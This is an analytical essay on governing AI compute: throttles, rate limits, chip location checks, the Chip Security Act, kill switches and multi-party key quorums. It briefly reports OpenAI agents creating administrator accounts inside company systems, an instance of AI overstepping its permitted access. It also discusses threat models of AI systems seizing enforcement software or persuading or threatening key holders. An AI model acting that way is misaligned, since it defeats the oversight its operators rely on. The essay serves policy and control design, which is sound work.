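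Nvidia tried again in May by making new RTX 3060 cards work only with a more recent driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that the limit would extend to three more models, but only on newly made cards.

The second version lasted longer, although miners gradually weakened it. Some programs recovered up to 70% of a card's normal speed, and others used the spare capacity to mine a second currency. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that on 7 May 2022, nearly a year after the new cards appeared, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit completely on some cards. In a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, one card's speed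 rose from 77 million to about 108 million calculations a second. A newer version of the limit still worked on two models.

By then, the limit was becoming less important. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. NVIDIA dropped the limit the following month. PC Gamer tested the new driver and confirmed the change in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

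The March failure is a warning for anyone who wants to control AI chips through software. NVIDIA signed the wrong file, so nobody had to break its cryptography. Offline licensing would have the same weakness. The Princeton circuits would avoid it if software really could not reach them, but a mistake in the circuits would be much harder to correct once the chips had been sold.

The later failure had more to do with money and time. The limit depended on recognising one kind of calculation, so programmers had a fixed target and could profit by defeating it. In March 2021, Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made a profit of around $5 a day. The Princeton throttles would leave that recognition to whoever sent the command, and an AI system might try to make its work look harmless.

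NVIDIA's limit could also succeed even if miners could get around it. A miner with half-speed cards needed twice as many to earn the same amount, which made the cards a worse investment. Throttling AI chips could similarly discourage a company trying to save money, but it might not deter an attacker willing to pay for more chips.

### Rate limits in the cloud

Businesses that use AI models through the cloud already face software throttles. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company restricts use to reduce misuse and manage capacity. It caps the number of requests each customer can make per minute, with separate limits for the tokens a model reads and writes. For Claude Fable 5.2, the standard limits on writing range from 100,000 to 800,000 tokens a minute. A customer's allowance refills continuously rather than at the start of each minute.

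Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow, so it may refuse requests during a sudden surge even if the customer is below the usual maximum. This could help if an intruder took over a little-used account and started thousands of agents. Amazon Web Services sets limits for each account, model and region, and may give new accounts lower limits, according to its *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

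These limits work by refusing requests. AWS says its service deliberately rejects some to keep customers within their quotas. Suppose a customer may receive 100,000 tokens a minute and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. If the provider cuts the limit to 20,000, the customer gets 20 answers a minute instead of 100, but each one arrives as quickly as before.

The difference matters for an agent that works alone. If each request takes 10 seconds and the agent waits for each answer before continuing, it makes six requests a minute, so a limit of 20 a minute wouldn't slow it. The hardware throttle in the earlier example, which stretches each request to 46 seconds, would cut it to about 1.3 a minute. With a large group of agents on one account, the rate limit would work much better, because it would cap their total output no matter how many chips the provider had.

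Rate limits also cause much less harm to other customers, because a provider can slow a single suspicious account, while throttling a chip slows every customer whose requests it is handling. Large providers already have these controls, so they could probably obey an order under H.R. 9917 to throttle a customer, even though the bill does not require them to have that ability.

Instead of slowing a model down, providers can send risky requests to a less capable one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a system that looks for suspicious hacking activity among users of GPT-5.3-Codex and sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills. Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to a less capable model. This is a more direct way to achieve one of the effects Ma and Forzani want from throttling, because the provider chooses the weaker model instead of hoping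 that a slower chip will force the switch.

These software controls are usually the better choice for an ordinary customer who may be misusing a model. But a customer can evade them by opening more accounts or switching providers, and they offer little protection if an AI system gains control of the software that enforces them. In July, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts inside the company's own systems. A throttle in the hardware would be most useful in a case like that, provided the agents couldn't also reach whoever was sending the commands.

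## The dispute over remote disabling of exported chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but prosecutors allege that smugglers keep getting them there. Since 2025, some members of Congress have backed a bill that would make chip companies help detect the smuggling. The bill has become part of a larger argument about whether anyone should be able to disable a chip after a foreign customer has paid for it.

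### Locating a chip, licensing it and switching it off

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, buys 1,000 American AI chips, and someone secretly ships 100 of them to Shenzhen, China. The public debate often mixes up three controls that might help.

A location check could reveal signs of smuggling. A trusted server in Singapore would send each chip a random number, the chip would sign it and send it back, and the server would time the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A reply within three milliseconds would show that the chip was within 300 kilometres of Singapore, a range that includes Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A busy network can also delay replies, so a slow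 reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. A smuggler who managed to copy a chip's private key could fake its replies from a computer in Johor.

A licence requirement, as in Petrie's designs, would stop the chips when their current permission ran out, whereas a remote off-switch would stop them only when somebody sent a command.

The difference matters most if the smuggler never connects the chips to the internet.

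| Control | What happens to the offline chips in Shenzhen | Who can stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | They fail the check but keep working | Nobody |
| Licence | They stop when their licences expire | Whoever issues the licences, by refusing to renew them |
| Remote off-switch | They keep working because the command never arrives | Whoever can send a valid command |

A remote off-switch would therefore do little to stop a careful smuggler. It would work best on the 900 chips still in Johor, because their owner, who has done nothing wrong, keeps them connected.

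### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. According to the House Select Committee on China, the House sponsors included Ted Lieu, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran. The original Senate text, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also told officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to require any extra mechanisms they found appropriate. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* concluded that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches, which is a reasonable reading because disabling a chip would modify its functionality.

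A later version is much milder. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a way of reliably verifying whether exported data-centre chips had been diverted to China or another country under an American arms embargo. It could choose among several methods:

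- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks using a trusted server, as in the Singapore example;
- anything else that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and customers. It could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The requirements would apply to companies that design chips, such as NVIDIA, but not to factories that only make them.

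The new version drops the study of ways to modify a chip's functionality. A new clause provides that nothing in the act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) Another clause does the same for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

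Those clauses are weaker than they look, because they don't forbid the Secretary from requiring kill switches and only avoid directing it. The act would let the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying any method considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future Secretary might argue that this includes an off-switch, although the act would also require the Secretary to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. The act also leaves the department's other export powers intact, and in June the department used those powers against Anthropic in an unprecedented way. If Congress doesn't want kill switches in exported chips, it could prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

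Some supporters of stricter controls think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act does not require periodic inspections to be random, so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and enhanced ones might take until December 2030.

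Another gap is that the June version does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirements to chips inside the United States. Chips bought there and smuggled abroad might therefore have no location check. NVIDIA could close this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip, which might also be simpler than making two versions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's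 Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

All three are in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), published on 9 December. Negotiators may have changed some of the June wording. NVIDIA led the lobbying that removed a similar measure from the previous year's bill, but this time both parties were angry with the company.

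### NVIDIA's reply to Beijing and Washington

In July 2025, after the United States had lifted its restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 processor, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. NVIDIA denied that there was one. Chinese companies could buy the H20 legally, so the concern was possible harm to lawful customers rather than smuggling.

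On 5 August, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, published the statement rejecting kill switches. Brodkin (2025), in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*, describes it as addressed to both governments. Reber denied the Chinese accusation and urged policymakers to reject any proposal that would make it true.

Reber argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut down a system, but hackers who gained control of a built-in switch could disable chips everywhere. This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch, and using different keys for different batches of chips would only limit the damage. The argument is much weaker against a location check, because an attacker who took over the check's server might fake the results or learn where the chips were but could not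 turn them off.

Reber also lists equipment that contains NVIDIA chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. Much of it probably falls outside the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

Reber's historical precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that critics of the AI Kill Switch Act also cite. He argues that the mere existence of that access undermined users' confidence. The comparison fits the loss of confidence better than the technology, because a chip can prove where it is or accept a licence without revealing a customer's data. The messages need to contain only random numbers, signatures and a few details about the chip.

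Reber's last objection is that kill switches would make customers lose trust in American technology. He compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving. He accepts software such as "find my phone" because it is optional and the user controls it. NVIDIA has not always followed this principle. Its limit on cryptocurrency mining slowed cards whether or not their owners agreed. But NVIDIA announced that limit before it sold the cards, and nobody could use it to shut down a hospital's computers during a diplomatic dispute.

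### The case for controls

Supporters of the act point out that a paper licence does little once a chip has left the country. Ansari notes that export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

Recent prosecutions suggest that chip smuggling is a real problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted in March for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. In one case, defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Such tricks might fool an inspector who counts boxes, but a dummy server could not pass a location check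 unless the smugglers had also copied the real chip's key.

The *Examiner* also describes an alleged plot to send 600 NVIDIA chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 each, far more than a single chip normally costs, so the 600 are probably servers with several chips each.

Some critics fear that a control might do more than its makers admit. One answer is to publish the design. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the part of a chip that enforces the rules. A buyer's engineers could then check that the design did not let this part read the customer's data. They would also need to check that the factory had followed the design.

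Disclosing how a chip works addresses concerns about hidden functions, but it doesn't settle who should control an off-switch. If the US government held the only key to a fully documented off-switch, a foreign customer would know exactly how its chips could be disabled but could not control whether they were.

### What NVIDIA has offered and conceded

NVIDIA now offers Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers can choose to use. This fits Reber's distinction between optional tools and built-in controls, but a smuggler would choose not to run it. NVIDIA or the government could make its use a condition of sale. The software would then no longer be entirely voluntary, but it could help against smuggling because a chip that stopped reporting would attract attention.

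NVIDIA may also think that compulsory location checks are more practical than its industry has admitted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

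Foster has an interest in making the act look practical, so his account is plausible but not conclusive. Ansari rates location software as achievable in the near term, and the act would let Commerce use inspections where the software didn't work.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that NVIDIA had complied with export controls. Senators asked whether he had knowingly helped to divert chips, and prosecutors are investigating a former NVIDIA customer in Singapore, Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Huang's testimony makes it harder to argue against checking where the chips go, but it does not support an off-switch, because finding missing chips and disabling them are separate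 tasks.

### Whether other countries would accept the controls

A government that can remotely disable another country's chips can threaten to do so in a dispute about something else, such as tariffs or military bases. The United States already has some of this power. It can refuse to sell more chips, and in June it showed it could cut foreigners off from an American model.

Refusing to sell more chips works slowly. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a country that could not buy more chips would have, after a year, about 38% of the computing power it would have had if it had kept pace. Its hospitals and banks could still run their existing systems. If its chips needed weekly licences from Washington, the country could lose all of that computing power within a week.

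The objection to American leverage is therefore sound when the United States alone controls the licences or the off-switch. A country with no good alternative might still buy the chips, so the prediction that other states will not accept such control is too strong. But that country would have a powerful reason to look for an alternative, perhaps from China, and the controls would not reach the computing power of any buyer that switched. The Chip Security Act seems to reflect this concern even about location checks. It would require Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and allow it to waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

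Location checks give the United States much less leverage than remote disabling, because they can't stop a chip. But they still give it information, because a register of every exported chip would show American officials how much computing power each ally had and who was using it. Officials could use this to decide whom to deny future sales. Allies may also resent checks that don't apply to American data centres. An ally's own regulator could reveal less by running the location servers and reporting only the chips that failed the check, but the United States would then have to trust the regulator.

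The act would require Commerce to recommend whether to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a country that accepted location checks might be able to buy more of them. The offer would be less attractive if the United States could switch the chips off remotely, because each additional chip would increase what the country could lose.

If the buyer's own government issued the licences, most of the objection would disappear. Malaysia could stop the chips in Johor during an emergency, but the United States could not stop them by refusing to sign a licence. Malaysia could also refuse to license chips that failed a location check, so the 100 stolen chips in Shenzhen would become useless when their licences ran out. Malaysia would need assurance that NVIDIA had not given the United States a second key or the ability to replace Malaysia's key through a firmware update.

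The United States would worry instead that a government could help smugglers by continuing to sign licences for their chips. This arrangement would suit a country that wants to control AI on its own territory, but it would not enforce American export rules against an uncooperative government.

Jointly held keys could give both countries a say. But if every party had to approve each renewal, the United States could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the objection would still apply. It would lose that power only if the other parties could renew the licences without it.

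## How a quorum works, and what it could do for AI

In an *m*-of-*n* quorum, an action takes effect only if at least *m* of *n* named parties agree. For example, a charity has a 2-of-3 quorum if its bank accepts a cheque only when at least two of its three trustees have signed it. Cryptography lets a machine apply the same rule and reject any order with too few signatures, whoever signed it. If several governments shared the keys to the chips in Johor, the number that had to sign a licence would determine what each could do alone.

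### How to split a key

The best-known way to divide a secret among several people, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A trusted dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it:

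- Ana gets (1, 10).
- Ben gets (2, 13).
- Chloe gets (3, 16).

Together, Ana and Ben can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it must be at 7 one step before Ana's point. Ana can't work this out alone, because a line through her point could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. For a quorum of three, the dealer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

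This method is vulnerable whenever the holders sign something, because they must combine their shares on one computer, which then briefly contains the whole key. An intruder on that computer could copy the key and sign alone from then on.

Threshold signatures remove this danger because nobody ever assembles the key. Ana's share is 10 and Ben's is 13, so the key is 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Suppose software turns a message into the number 5, and the signature is the key times that number, or 35. Ana multiplies her share by 5 to get 50, and Ben multiplies his to get 65. Anyone can then combine their results with the same formula, 2 × 50 − 65 = 35, to produce the correct signature without Ana or Ben revealing a share or calculating the key. In this toy version, anyone could divide 35 by 5 to find the key, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse.

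A simpler alternative is to give every party a complete key and have the machine count the valid signatures. This gives the machine a record of who signed, which a standard threshold signature doesn't provide. But the machine also has to store every party's public key, which is awkward for a chip with keys fixed in its circuitry. With a threshold signature, the chip needs only one public key, and the parties can issue new shares when a member joins or leaves without changing the chip. They would have to make sure former members destroyed their old shares, since enough old shares could still produce a signature.

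### How many signatures to require

A higher threshold makes abuse harder but also makes it harder to act at all. Suppose there are five key holders. Each is reachable with probability 0.9 and corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least three is the sum of the chances of reaching exactly three, exactly four and all five:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

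The same method gives the other figures.

| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that corrupt holders can block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five signatures is a good compromise if abuse and obstruction are about equally harmful. Requiring all five nearly eliminates the risk of corrupt holders acting alone, but it lets any single holder block the rest.

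These figures can be badly wrong if the holders aren't independent. Suppose all five work for one company, whose chief executive can make any of them sign. If there is a 5% chance that the chief executive is corrupt, the chance of abuse is at least 5%, however many signatures the rule requires. Even a 2% chance that an attacker knows a flaw in the signing software all five use raises the chance of abuse under the 3-of-5 rule from 0.12% to 2.1%. An AI system that could break into one holder's machine could probably break into four identical ones, so the holders should use different software as well as work for different employers.

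The table also covers only a single decision, but a licence needs regular renewal. With daily licences and one attempt at each renewal, a 3-of-5 quorum would fail about three times a year. If licences lasted a week and the holders could try every day, even a unanimity rule would fail only about one week in 500, if absences on one day were independent of those on the next. But a refusal might then not take effect for a week.

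### Who can stop a system that needs permission to run

Suppose a system stops unless *m* of *n* holders renew its licence. If *r* holders refuse, the renewal fails when *n* − *r* is less than *m*, so stopping the system takes at least *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. That means three refusals under a 3-of-5 rule and two under a 4-of-5 rule. If all five holders must renew, one refusal is enough, so each holder has a kill switch.

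By contrast, if a system runs until a quorum orders it to stop, and all five members must agree on the order, any one of them can keep it running.

Whether agreement is needed to stop an AI system or to keep it running can matter more than who the parties are. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask for a shutdown and a judge would have to grant it, so if they disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, it would keep running. If the same department and judge both had to sign a chip's licence for it to run, the same disagreement would stop the chip.

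A designer could also separate a brief pause from a lasting stop. All five holders might normally have to sign each day's licence, but if someone refused, any three could restart the system after 24 hours. Each holder could then pause the system but not stop it permanently on their own. The rules would have to limit how often one holder could do this, or a hostile holder could pause the system every day.

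A forum post, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, takes the idea of refusal further. It proposes running an AI system entirely on encrypted data, so that the system could exchange readable information with the outside world only through a quorum of key holders. If the holders saw it behaving badly, they could destroy enough of their key shares to cut it off permanently. The post acknowledges that the encryption would need an extremely large amount of computing power. One commenter replied that giving several people keys to the server room's power switch would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the switch was not the weak part. An AI system could persuade or threaten the key holders, or convince them that it was harmless. The author conceded that people are the weakest link but argued that encryption would also make a stolen copy of the model useless. Destroying shares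 also seems unwise, because the holders could not reverse a mistake and refusing to use the shares would stop the system just as well.

### The key at the root of the internet

The best working example of a quorum protects the Domain Name System, which turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a computer. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the address. The keys behind these signatures form a chain in which each key is used to authenticate those one level below, starting from a single master key for the whole internet. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the naming system, keeps this key in secure facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

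The rules are in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025); IANA is the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the key. The policy sets two different thresholds:

- To use the key, three of seven "crypto officers" must activate the device that contains it. They come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, to the affiliate that operates the key or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.
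- To recover the key from its encrypted backups if the devices fail, five of seven people must combine their shares of another key, which protects the backups. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

The master key normally stays whole inside the device, so the officers unlock it without having to assemble it. Their smart cards are in safe deposit boxes at the facilities, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. The policy publishes the cards' PIN, which is 11223344 for all of them, so the protection comes from the locked boxes, the separate people and the witnesses.

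About four times a year, officers travel to one of the facilities for a "key signing ceremony", which normally produces three months of signatures. Staff follow a published script and stream the event online, and any participant can interrupt. The 62nd ceremony took place on 12 August 2026, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that in the first ten years, staff solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. Then two ceremonies in a row had serious problems.

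On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff were upgrading the locks in El Segundo when a safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay and raised the possibility of moving to Culpeper. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off some of the lock's defences against burglars. The staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. All the officers it needed had been willing to act, but they had to wait for the safe to be opened.

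The pandemic was a harder test. The 41st ceremony was due in April 2020, and the existing signatures would expire at the end of June. Without new ones, much of the internet could have been unable to look up addresses from July. The officers lived in different countries to make it harder for them to conspire, and now they couldn't travel. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat like this.

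ICANN's board approved four options on 16 April, which ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks from best to worst:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Use only officers and staff who live in the United States.
3. Use only people based in Los Angeles, without the required officers in the room.
4. Stop signing the root zone altogether.

The plan also said who could decide to move to each option, and only the board could approve the last one. ICANN chose the third option. Four of the seven officers for the ceremony sent their credentials to four staff members in Los Angeles, then watched by video and could object. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people would be in the room, and that they would produce nine months of signatures so that nobody had to meet again that year. The next ceremony listed in IANA's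 *Key Signing Ceremonies* was in February 2021.

Myasoedov (2020) objected to using the officers' credentials in their absence, warning on a mailing list in March that it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. That seems not to have happened, probably because ICANN consulted the officers, explained its reasons and let anyone watch. But Myasoedov had identified a real limit on the officers' power, because they can't shut the system down by staying away. Under the formula, five absences out of seven would block a ceremony. However, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if the officers can't come and time is short.

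This arrangement is reasonable for the internet. Davies explains that it mainly guards against *undetected* access, because ICANN can replace the key if it discovers a break-in. The same design would be less reassuring for AI. If a government forced its way past a quorum to train a dangerous model, the other members might find out the same day, but replacing the key would not remove the model.

Replacing a key is also slow. ICANN generated the current root key in April 2024 but began signing with it only on 11 October 2026, because computers around the world first had to be updated to trust it. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that the change finished on schedule, although ICANN was investigating reports of problems on some systems. ICANN could move faster in an emergency, but an authority could not replace a key fixed in a chip's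 circuits.

The officers also have an easier job than an AI quorum would. They check that staff follow a script everyone has already agreed on, while an AI quorum would have to decide whether a system is too dangerous to keep running.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

American military rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other takes a wrong or unauthorised step. Any two qualified people can fill the roles, and either can halt the work by refusing to take part, so this is a 2-of-2 quorum among whoever is on duty.

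The two-person rule protects against a rogue or careless individual, but it does not divide the power to decide. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the rule helps ensure that nobody acts without such an order. The two people usually belong to the same military and answer to the same commanders, so although they act independently of each other, neither is independent of the government.

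An AI company could use a similar rule for its weights, requiring two engineers to approve any copy that leaves its servers. This would be a sensible defence against theft by one employee, but it would not restrain the company's management, which could order both engineers to approve.

### Proposals for AI

Today, no publicly known quorum of independent parties controls whether a frontier model trains or runs. Some companies may require two employees to approve sensitive actions, but one organisation is still in charge. In June a single cabinet secretary issued the order against Fable 5, and OpenAI's own staff decide when to use its Control Room. In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of a system that would let several parties jointly control training.

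*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chips could refuse to start a risky training run, or a risky use of a finished model, until every required party had signed the job. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold these "votes" and "vetoes". The paper describes the scheme as speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios.

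The permissive action link, a security device on nuclear weapons, has been cited as a precedent and described as requiring several authorised people. The comparison is a little misleading. A permissive action link is essentially a coded lock whose code comes down the chain of command, so it is closer to a licence from a central authority than to a vote among independent parties.

The proposal's main attraction is that no company or government could start a dangerous training run alone. But Sastry and colleagues recognise that a veto concentrates power in whoever holds it. They note that in other areas of policy, giving many people a veto has blocked progress, even towards the goals the vetoes were meant to protect. For example, a member of an AI quorum who disliked a developer might veto its model, even if the model would have helped defend hospitals against hackers.

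The members would also need enough information to judge each run, but developers would worry about revealing trade secrets to a rival or a foreign government. Sastry and colleagues suggest studying zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that a run would stay below a certain amount of computing power without disclosing how the model worked. This would help with rules about quantities, but it is much less clear how to prove that a model will be safe.

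Ansari lists several unsettled practical questions, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the members, how much delay the approvals would add and what to do when a member doesn't respond. The last is hard because counting silence as refusal lets a member block a run by ignoring the request, while counting it as consent lets an attacker win approval by cutting off the members who would object. Treating silence as refusal seems right for a new training run, because a week's delay is rarely disastrous, but it would be more dangerous for a licence that keeps a hospital's AI system working.

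A single approval at the start would also leave the members with no say if the model developed alarming abilities halfway through. They could instead approve a 100-day run in ten stages and review test results before each one. A refusal would stop the run within ten days, and the developer could keep the work already done.

Petrie recommends a quorum for the keys that would license his security blocks, mainly to protect the keys from theft. His design doesn't cover who should authorise the chips or how. A quorum can also be used to share a decision, but only if the key holders are free to refuse. Five officials who all follow one regulator's instructions make the regulator's key harder to steal, but they don't limit what the regulator can do.

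### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed plan for sharing decisions. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can observe everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing power went into a model, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

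A quorum could control such a device in two main ways. It could set general rules, such as a limit on the computing power for any training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules would need signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of all participating states. A quorum could also issue operating licences, which particular owners would need for certain jobs or even to use their chips at all. A licence might need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them.

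The choice matters a great deal. Suppose there are five governments:

| Who must sign a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 5 | The least careful government licenses everyone |
| A majority | 3 | Three governments act against the other two |
| All five | 1 | Any government can hold the others to ransom |

General rules are harder to abuse than licences because they normally apply to everyone. A state that wanted to hurt a rival's AI industry by lowering the limit on training would also hurt its own. With a licence, it could vote to cut off a single company. But a general rule is little use against a company that has done something dangerous which the chip can't detect. The chip can recognise a calculation but not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for flaws in software, which might be to repair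 them or to exploit them.

The devices might also have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. This would keep their rules and security current. But if a majority of governments had to sign each update and they couldn't agree on the next one, every chip would stop when the old rules expired, including those in hospitals.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a softer fallback, in which a chip with expired rules or an expired licence returns to a basic set of permitted work, such as jobs on small clusters of chips. The rules could also include some kinds of work that nobody could ever forbid. A government that withheld its signature could then delay a giant training run, but it couldn't threaten another country's hospitals. This is probably the best answer to deadlock, because a member would gain much less by refusing.

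Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing would have great potential for abuse. They argue that requiring several major states to approve every rule would reduce that risk, and that governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway if they came to believe AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology. A less intrusive version would only confirm what chips were doing and leave governments to respond, so no state would gain new power to switch off another's chips.

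Even a perfect device could not bind its members forever, because a country that can make advanced chips could leave by making new ones without the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could still hold if the country that broke it had no more than a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

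A simple calculation shows why these numbers might be consistent. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. The result depends heavily on what leaders believe. If they thought the chance of catastrophe was only 1%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.11 and they would be tempted to do it.

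Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but they expect that making it physically secure enough could take several years. Rival states would also need to trust the factories.

### Who should hold the keys

The developer knows the most about its model and can act the fastest, but it loses money whenever the model stops. It should be able to stop the model alone, but its consent should never be necessary for a stop. If the other members depend on the developer's account of what the model is doing, they may all make the same mistake. OpenAI's staff saw no reason to stop their agents on 27 June, and five outsiders reading the staff's assessment would probably have signed the licence.

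A quorum therefore needs at least one member with its own access to the evidence. A government testing body is the obvious candidate, because it can employ specialists and require companies to cooperate. It also has democratic legitimacy that an auditor chosen by the developer would lack. But the government might want to use the model for surveillance or to punish a company it dislikes.

Courts offer some protection against this, since judges are supposed to be independent of ministers and have to give reasons for their decisions. But they are poorly suited to signing a licence every day or assessing a technical alert at three in the morning. A judge would be more useful in deciding whether a stop should continue after the first few days. Representatives of civil society, such as academics or consumer groups, could witness decisions and raise the alarm, much as the internet's crypto officers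 do. But they are unelected, and someone has to choose them. An individual may also be easier to bribe or threaten than an institution.

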